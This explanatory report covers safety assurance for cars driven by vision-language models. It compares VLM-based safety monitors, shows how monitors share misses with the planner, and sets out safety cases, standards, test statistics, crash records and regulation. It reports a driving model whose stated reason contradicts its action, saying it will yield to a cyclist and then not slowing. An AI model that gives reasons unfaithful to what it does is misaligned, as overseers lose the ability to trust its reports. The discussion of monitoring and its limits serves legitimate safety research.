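The vehicle's software rejects any path that leaves less than a minimum distance to an object ahead. Engineers can easily inspect this rule, but it covers only objects that a sensor has detected. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, the rule won't exclude a path that passes too close to them. Lidar and radar can detect the pedestrian when glare blinds the camera, but they can't reliably detect someone completely hidden by a van. The car therefore also needs a rule that limits its speed wherever a person could step out.

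A learned check can cover risks that are hard to write as rules. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew planned paths on front-camera images from the CARLA simulator and asked a VLM whether each path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1%.

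The researchers then trained a linear probe on each model's activations. They set its alarm threshold using conformal prediction, which relies on examples with known outcomes. With 99 unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the basic method sets a threshold that flags 90 of them. If new scenes come from the same mix as the examples, the monitor will miss at most 10% of unsafe paths on average. The full method also gives more weight to examples that resemble the current scene.

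| Version of the Qwen monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Full method, but one correction for safe and unsafe examples | 70.9% | 15.4% |
| Full method, but the same thresholds in every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Full method, but without the probe | 99.2% | 95.6% |

Every version that caught more unsafe paths also flagged more safe ones. The full method flagged about half of the safe paths, and a car that braked hard each time would be unusable. The scenes were deliberately difficult, so the rate might be lower in ordinary traffic. But the calibration and test scenes came from the same three families (sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and walls), so the 10% limit may not hold on a street with low sun. The percentages are also based on video frames instead of collisions, and an alarm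 just before impact counts as much as one two seconds earlier.

### What a second of reasoning costs

At 72 km/h, a car travels 20 metres during one second of reasoning. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33 metres, for a total of about 53. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends diagnosing a problem may lead to a collision.

Some VLM monitors are fast enough to act while the car is driving, while others can only review what has already happened. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a VLM that watches the road alongside the normal driving software and hands control to a fail-safe system when it detects a danger. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to predict what a scene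 requires, such as stopping, and compares that with what the car did. The lane-aware monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu and colleagues) uses a second model to judge whether Alpamayo 1.5's path matches its stated reason.

| Monitor | Dangers caught | False alarms | Median or typical delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runwal and colleagues, 16-bit model | 51 of 66 | 84 of 180 | 0.49 s | 10 m |
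| Runwal and colleagues, 4-bit model | 7 of 66 | 18 of 180 | 0.44 s | 9 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 84 of 110 | 16 of 125 | 46.9 s | 938 m |
| Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judge | 7 of 9 | 21 of 91 | 3.75 s | 75 m |
| Yu and colleagues, Jev 1.14 as judge | 7 of 9 | 38 of 91 | 0.10 s | 2 m |

The rows can't be used to rank the monitors because they cover different scenes and use different definitions of danger. Jev 1.14 is fast because it outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, but it raised the most false alarms of the four judges.

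Runwal and colleagues' monitor checked a new stretch of video every two seconds. At its false-alarm rate, it would raise about 840 false alarms in an uneventful hour. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 saved only a twentieth of a second and made the monitor miss nearly everything it was meant to catch. Its overall accuracy still rose from 59.8% to 68.7%, because most of the video was normal and it raised fewer false alarms.

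They also set two targets for the monitor. At least 80% of its alarms should be real, and it should catch at least 90% of hazards. The paper reports that the system meets the first target with 82.8%, but this result comes from still photographs of damaged roads. On video, only 37.8% of the 16-bit model's alarms were real. No tested version met both targets, and the researchers conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

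Adejumo and colleagues' monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. The missed pedestrian is an error of the second kind. All the clips were AI-generated, so these rates may not carry over to real roads. The monitor judges the car's motion after the fact, so it is better suited to finding errors in recordings, where its 47-second delay does no harm.

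### Misses that the model and the monitor share

The chance that both the model and its monitor miss a hazard is:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the model missed)

If the model and the monitor each miss 1 hazard in 100 and their errors are independent, they both miss 1 hazard in 10,000. If the monitor instead misses half of the hazards that the model misses, they both miss about 1 in 200, which is fifty times as many. Testing the monitor alone would show a 99% success rate in both cases.

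An evaluator therefore has to test the monitor on hazards that the model itself missed. Marques and colleagues came close to this by using unsafe paths from a driving model, SimLingo. If SimLingo planned an unsafe path once in 100 cases and the Qwen monitor missed 10.4% of those, an unsafe path would go undetected in about 1 case in 1,000.

Glare on a shared camera image can make the planner and the monitor fail together. Shared training data can too, though this is less obvious. If the same VLM labelled the recordings used to train both, they may have learned from labels that omitted the same pedestrians. Two models distilled from the same teacher can also share its weaknesses.

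Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but its earlier post describes one decoder that produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. The driving system, the simulator and the "Critic", which reviews driving for mistakes, also come from the same foundation model. Waymo warns that without a robust Critic the driving system risks "grading its own homework". Components built from one model don't necessarily miss all the same errors, and fixed physical limits add a different kind of check. Only the rate at which the layers miss the same error could show how independent they are, and the posts don't give that rate.

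### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

The car can reduce the risk by slowing down before any check has determined whether someone is behind the van. With a one-second delay before braking, it needs about 20 metres to stop from 38 km/h, but less than 10 from 23 km/h.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a fallback controller for a driving VLA that cuts speed by 40%, forbids lane changes and keeps a 5-metre following distance. Neither of the conditions for activating it occurred in the benchmark runs, so any benefit came from permanent limits on steering and throttle. The results therefore can't show whether the fallback would work when a car needed it, although *Vision-Language-Action Safety* cites the work as an example of real-time safety supervision.

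A vehicle that slows down only when its model's confidence is low may miss errors caused by glare, because Qwen3.5-9B stayed just as confident when glare made it less accurate. A single threshold may also not suit every situation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found in *When and How Severely* that a single limit on image noise for Alpamayo-R1 was stricter than some driving situations required. The model tolerated more noise in scenes with stop signals than in lane keeping, but the share of high-severity errors was about four times as high in the stop-signal scenes. A threshold should therefore reflect how severe an error would be as well as how likely it is.

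The vehicle's response to an alarm also affects how many false alarms are acceptable. At the strictest setting of the lane-aware monitor, 77% to 88% of alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but the monitor caught only 27% to 42% of the paths that contradicted the reasons given for them. At the loosest setting, it caught at least 88% of these paths, but most alarms were false. Yu and colleagues suggest the strict setting for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loose one for logging a plan for later review.

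Stopping in a safe place also requires a path, and the model that has just failed shouldn't plan it. An abrupt stop in the lane could cause a rear-end collision, so the car needs a separate planner with working sensors and a map. It also needs a rule for when the VLM gives no usable answer. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a system for autonomous ships that selects a safe default manoeuvre if the VLM's answer is late or invalid. In a small test with artificial hazards, the system's fast anomaly detector caught every hazard and also flagged about 4% of normal images. The detector ran at most once per second, which suits a ship better than a car on a residential street.

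Remote help would come too late to protect the pedestrian. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff don't watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car requests help, and the car can reject their advice. A car that has missed the pedestrian has no reason to send a request. Even if it did, at 20 metres per second it would travel 6 to 10 metres during Waymo's median delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds each way, plus the distance covered while a person considered the request. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which may be enough for cars that have stopped and need advice on how to continue.

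US Senator Markey's office questioned seven operators, including Waymo and Tesla. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous remote advice, but the office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo incident as a reason to doubt this.

### Why a stated reason is a poor alarm

If glare hides the pedestrian, the model may write "keep lane because the road is clear" and plan a path straight ahead. The reason and the path agree, so a monitor that compares them raises no alarm. In Yu and colleagues' main test, two of the nine unsafe paths matched their reasons, and so did five of 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes.

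People had also already removed the unreliable reasons for the monitor, which wouldn't happen in a car. Eight of the 17 original unsafe paths were paired with those removed reasons. Only three of the eight reasons that involved yielding, the right decision on the example street, were reliable. Even so, the comparison has some value as an extra signal. It caught seven of the nine remaining unsafe paths, while a simple rule based on closeness to other road users caught four and raised 33 false alarms.

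A sudden change in the model's stated reason might also serve as an alarm. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or lighting changes to 1,996 driving scenes and compared Alpamayo-R1's outputs before and after. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. Under mild noise, a changed reason correctly flagged 78.7% of the paths that moved more than 5 metres and falsely flagged 4.1% of the rest.

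Those distances combine the gaps at all 64 points of the path, so 5 metres can mean a gap of only about 0.6 metres at each point. A path that moved wasn't necessarily unsafe, since mild noise raised the average error by only a centimetre. A car has no clean copy of a glare-damaged image to compare with, so it would have to alter the image it has and run the model again, and each run took 8 to 15 seconds.

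A better use of the reason would be to compare it with another sensor's detections. If lidar detects a pedestrian whom the reason doesn't mention, a monitor could make the car brake. But this works only if the reason is faithful to the planned path. Otherwise, the path may already include braking that the text leaves out, and the monitor would raise an unnecessary alarm. Worse, the monitor wouldn't raise an alarm if the text mentions the pedestrian but the path doesn't account for them. Alpamayo 1.5 showed a similar mismatch when it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then didn't slow down. Comparing the path directly with the lidar detection avoids both errors and doesn't need the written reason.

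## How the evidence enters a safety case

A company that has run all these tests still has to explain why the results show that its car is acceptably safe on streets where it hasn't been tested. A safety case presents that explanation and the evidence for it, so that a regulator or independent assessor can look for mistakes before the car drives itself.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

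Suppose a company claims that its model detects pedestrians behind parked vans, and its evidence is a score of 95% on hazard questions. The company argues that a model could score this high only by detecting the people in the images. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step like this. DriveBench provides one by showing that GPT-4o kept 97% of its planning score when the images were black. The 95% score may be accurate, but it no longer supports the claim. The company has to answer the defeater, for example by running its own questions on black images, or state that it accepts the remaining risk.

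Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes defeaters a formal part of the case, so developers have to look for reasons why the system might be unsafe as well as collect evidence that it is safe. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cars that a single network drives. It describes five kinds of argument step, which the table applies to the example street.

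| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim specific | "Safe near parked vans" becomes "stops before reaching a person who steps out" |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into simpler ones | Detecting the person, planning to brake, stopping in time |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | "Stops in the simulator" replaces "stops on the street" |
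| Calculation | Supports a claim with numbers | A limit on the failure rate, worked out from the number of test clips |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches a result to a claim | Recordings of a dummy pedestrian in real glare |

Some steps in a safety case need a side claim to justify them. Testing in a simulator instead of on the street is reasonable only if the simulator's glare, brakes and pedestrians are realistic enough, and this side claim needs its own evidence. Most of the driving tests described so far would need such a claim, because they used simulators, edited images or recordings.

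*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates the risk argument, which traces how the developer has reduced each hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the risk argument. Most interpretability results belong in the confidence argument. A probe that finds the pedestrian in the model's activations can be a reason to expect good test results to carry over to other streets, but it doesn't make the car safer. The exception is a monitor that uses the activations while the car is driving, since that can reduce the risk directly.

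*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) warns against collecting evidence before writing the argument, because the argument then tends to fit whatever evidence is available. It cites earlier work that links this bias to severe aviation incidents. A team that already has a good score on hazard questions will be tempted to build its case around that score. If the team starts from the claim that the car stops in time, it will notice sooner that none of the questions test this.

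### What the standards contribute

Five standards are relevant to a safety case for an automated car. The table refers to SAE Levels 3 and 4, which are grades of automation. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted, while at Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions.

| Standard | What it contributes | A question it raises on the example street |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Managing risks from electrical and electronic faults | Does the car stay safe if the front camera fails? |
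| ISO 21448 | Managing risks from a system that works as built but isn't good enough, and from foreseeable misuse | Does glare make the model miss the pedestrian? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety process for AI components, covering data, testing and monitoring | Did the training data include enough half-hidden people in low sun? |
| ISO/TS 5083 | An overall safety framework for automated driving, particularly at Levels 3 and 4 | Do the model, its monitor and the brakes work together when there is no driver to take over? |
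| UL 4600 | Criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable | Does the evidence support the claim about pedestrians? |

When glare makes the model miss the pedestrian, no component has broken, so ISO 26262 alone would not cover the problem, but ISO 21448 does. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A half-hidden pedestrian in low sun is a known hazardous scenario. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe verification as testing the known hazards and validation as searching for unknown ones, for instance with randomised simulations.

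Patel and colleagues also distinguish between learned systems that generalise poorly, which react unpredictably to new events, and those that lack robustness, which behave inconsistently when inputs are similar. According to Hodge and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to test for both weaknesses with synthetic edge cases, but leaves open how to measure the results. The standard therefore sets no limit against which to judge the 12.6-point drop in Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy under glare, so the developer has to propose and defend one.

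The standards appear to give less guidance on explanation. In their overviews of the standards, Hodge and colleagues and Chen and colleagues cover hazards, data, testing and monitoring, but neither group mentions a requirement that a model give reasons for its decisions. Both value traceability, which here means linking claims to their evidence. A company could therefore leave the model's stated reasons out of its safety case, but if it relies on them, it needs evidence that they are faithful.

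Chen and colleagues consider it difficult to justify an end-to-end driving system by standards alone, because such new technology lacks validated standards. UL 4600 gives criteria for assessing a safety case but, as Loba and colleagues point out, no process for building one, so it doesn't fill that gap.

### A safety case for SimLingo

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose a method called RAISE and try it on SimLingo. Their main concern is that a passenger can tell the car to do something dangerous, a hazard that older driving systems didn't have. For example, the car might obey an instruction to reverse without checking what is behind it.

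The method extends a standard hazard analysis:

1. List what the system should do. SimLingo has five functions: processing the camera images properly, reaching the destination, commenting on the scene, aligning its actions, and rejecting dangerous instructions.
2. List the driving situations. There are nine, such as changing lanes, overtaking, stopping and reversing.
3. Work out what happens if a function fails in each situation, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be.
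4. Set a safety goal for each high-priority hazard.
5. List "safe events", meaning what should happen when the passenger's instruction is reasonable.

The researchers added the last step, which is useful. They use one reusable pattern to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another to argue that it accepts suitable ones, so a model that refused every command couldn't satisfy both.

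The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in a context that includes the CARLA simulator, a camera as the only sensor, and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Even a complete case would therefore not cover driving on real streets.

The pattern's nine situations all describe what the car itself is doing, and none describes the light, the weather or a hidden pedestrian. Failing to detect the person behind the van in the example street would come under the function of processing camera images, but the researchers develop the argument mainly for instructions. They leave robustness to ambiguous or adversarial instructions, inconsistent perception, uncertainty and explainability to future work. The listed functions include SimLingo's commentary, but the stated function is only that it can comment on the scene. It could do this even if its comments had no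 connection to its path.

RAISE is also better at organising support for a claim than at finding reasons to doubt it. For each lowest-level claim, its published algorithm finds suitable evidence in the system's documentation and attaches it. The researchers write that the goals can reveal remaining safety deficits, but the algorithm has no step for handling a claim that lacks good evidence or has evidence against it. Marques and colleagues found such contrary evidence for SimLingo. Using deliberately difficult scenes in CARLA, they collected enough unsafe paths from the model to test a monitor on them. A safety case for SimLingo would have to address that result even if the model were used only in simulation.

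### One branch for the pedestrian behind the van

A claim for the example street has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. The claim could be that, on residential streets within the operational design domain, the car doesn't hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle if prompt, firm braking could have prevented the collision.

The condition at the end is fair, because no car can stop for someone who steps out a metre ahead. But it also creates a loophole, because driving faster past parked vans makes more collisions unavoidable, and unavoidable collisions don't count against the claim. The branch therefore needs a separate subclaim about speed.

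| Subclaim | Main evidence | Defeater | Test that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car passes parked vehicles slowly enough | Speeds in closed-loop runs | It slows only when a person is already visible | Runs with nobody in sight |
| The model detects the visible part of a person | Hazard questions on paired scenes, with and without the person | It answers from the wording or from cameras that the driving task doesn't use | Black images, then the driving task's own cameras |
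| It still does so in glare and rain | Corruption tests | Synthetic glare differs from a low sun | Recordings of a dummy pedestrian at sunset |
| The person's presence changes the path | Counterfactual tests that remove the person | The car was already braking in the motion history | Clips that start before the driver reacts |
| The car stops in time | Closed-loop tests | The simulator's brakes or pedestrians are unrealistic | Track tests with a moving dummy |
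| Something else catches the model's misses | Monitor tests on scenes that the model got wrong | Glare blinds both | The same tests in real glare |
| The results apply to the car on sale | Records of software, cameras and test locations | The tests used the large teacher model | The same tests on the student model in the car |

Hazard questions support one of the seven subclaims. They can be run on thousands of scenes, which makes them a good way to find the kinds of van, clothing or lighting that deserve a closed-loop or track test. Closed-loop tests could still show whether the car stops without the hazard questions, but no number of correct answers could replace the closed-loop and track tests.

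None of the subclaims relies on the model's written reasons, so this branch doesn't need tests that edit the text. It would need them if the company cited as evidence that engineers had read the reasons for 10,000 clips and found them sensible. The argument would then need a side claim that the reasons reflect what produced the paths, and the results for Alpamayo 1.5 would be a serious defeater for that claim.

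A company can also deal with a defeater by narrowing the claim. If it can't show that the model handles low sun, it can exclude low sun from the operational design domain. It then has to show that the car detects low sun and responds safely, perhaps by slowing down or pulling over. Loba and colleagues use this kind of argument, about operating at the limits of the operational design domain, as the worked example in their 2026 paper.

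### What 600 clips without a failure can show

Suppose the company tests the car on 600 independent clips of pedestrians stepping out from behind vehicles, and it stops in time in all of them. The formula that gave the number of clips a test needs also gives the highest failure rate p still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 600 = 0.5%

A car that failed in one case out of 200 would pass all 600 clips about one time in 20. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.8%, and three raise it to about 1.3%. AUTOPILOT-VQA has only slightly more than 600 clips, so even a perfect score on it couldn't support a much stronger claim.

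Whether 0.5% is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. If a car met such a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), a 0.5% failure rate would mean one failure every 200,000 miles. For comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 18,723 police-reported pedestrian crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving in four American urban areas, or about one every 12 million miles. To show that the automated car fails no more often than that, the company would need about 36,000 clips without a failure. The comparison is rough because not every test failure would become a police-reported crash.

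The calculation also assumes that the clips are independent. If they come from 60 streets, with ten clips each, the ten may succeed or fail largely together. A common approximation for the effective number of clips is:

effective clips = clips / (1 + (clips per street − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between clips from the same street is 0.5, the 600 clips provide as much evidence as about 109 independent clips, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.7%.

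Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a company tests ten versions of its software on 600 new clips each, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.5%, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes without a failure. The safety case should therefore report every attempt, including the failed ones.

No calculation can extend the result to scenes that the sample didn't cover. If all 600 clips come from overcast days, the limit of 0.5% doesn't apply in low sun. It also doesn't apply to a later version of the software, unless the company can show that the update didn't affect how the car responds to pedestrians.

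### The case for judging a car by its crash record

Some argue that a company doesn't need to explain its model if the car demonstrably crashes less often than human drivers do. A crash record covers the whole vehicle, including the sensors, monitor and brakes, and comes from driving on real streets.

The strongest independent evidence for this side is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They examined crash reports that companies had to file from July 2021 to December 2024. Automated-vehicle companies report even tiny scrapes, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. The 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public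 roads with the automation in use. The researchers judged 159 of these crashes serious enough to report, and 64 of the 159 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crashes with nonfatal injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
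| Crashes involving a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Researchers compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas without needing to know how Waymo's networks work. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower. Deciding which incidents count is partly subjective, but earlier studies using other methods found similar reductions of 55% and 64%.

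The difference is partly because nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be injured, and because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers caution that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a system "safe".

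There is much less evidence about the hazard on the example street. Waymo had one reportable crash with a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The interval runs from a 97% reduction to a 69% increase, so the record doesn't show that Waymo is safer for pedestrians, although it may well be.

The record is also weak evidence about a car driven by a VLA. Waymo's VLM only supplies hints, and Waymo credits its safe operation at scale partly to lidar and radar, which a camera-based model like Alpamayo doesn't use. A company launching its first VLA has no record and could build one only by putting the car on the road, presumably with safety drivers and in easy conditions at first.

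### The case for knowing why the car behaves as it does

Others point out that crash records accumulate too slowly to measure how often the worst outcomes happen. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles the study covers for Waymo. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles, though the study covers only about 50 million of them, and no new company is close to 136 million.

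Looking inside a model can reveal a fault before it causes a crash, as it did with GTRS, the planner that treated a car ahead as a sign of a red light. A fleet might drive for a long time before the same problem appeared in its crash record.

Software updates are another difficulty, because a record combines results from versions that no longer exist. But Teoh and colleagues note that their result resembles the earlier ones, even though Waymo changed its technology and expanded its operating area in the meantime. A company with a long record can argue that its process for testing updates works, even if it can't fully explain each new version. That argument is less convincing when the update replaces the planner with a different kind of model.

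An investigator can't work out what caused a particular crash from a low average crash rate. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. It needs to find out why the car hit the child and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Companies also have reason to care about single crashes, since one was enough to end Uber's programme and another was enough to end Cruise's.

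Crash records also leave out problems that don't end in a collision. An opinion piece in Streetsblog, an American transport publication, cites robotaxis blocking emergency crews or passing school buses. It argues that a car should recognise when a situation is outside its normal limits, and that the company should specify what the car does then.

These are good reasons to find out what a car's behaviour depends on, but they don't show that the car needs to write explanations or that engineers need to understand every activation. The object-removal test would work on the school-zone crash even if the model produced no text. Waymo argues that nobody can build trust with a "black box", but the remedy it describes is a separate check on the planned path, not an explanation of how the model chose that path.

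A safety case needs interpretability evidence when its argument depends on how the model works. If a company claims that its car will be safe on untested streets because the model bases its braking on pedestrians rather than parked vans, it has to show that the model works this way. If it claims only that the car is safe on streets like those in a large and representative test, the test results may be enough. Interpretability therefore matters most to companies without a long record, which have to extrapolate furthest from what they have tested. Current interpretability methods aren't reliable enough to support much extrapolation.

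### What regulators require

The vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a framework built around a safety case and a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to UN News (2026), auditors must check those procedures throughout the system's life. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, which is a side claim the safety case needs whenever simulated streets replace real ones.

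In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, likewise notes that the rules don't reduce safety to a single performance metric. The proposal for one of the two texts, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and real-world tests, and for monitoring after the cars go on sale.

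This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the quality of the assessment very important. Two authorities could disagree about how much the same hazard-question score supports a claim. Guidance on evidence is meant to make such decisions more consistent, but it was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revised version due in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

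National rules still matter. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark for automated vehicles, which is a higher standard than the average driver in the IIHS study. A company seeking approval in the European Union or China has to find out which requirements apply there, including how much of the UN texts the authorities have adopted.

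Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In June 2025 it raised the reporting thresholds, bringing them closer to those for human drivers. Streetsblog reports that the agency warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, and said later that month that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

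American companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can count their crashes but can't calculate crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present data are inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month, location and whether anyone was supervising the car. Without these reports, a company could put a VLA on American roads and outsiders couldn't tell whether the car crashed more or less often than a human driver.
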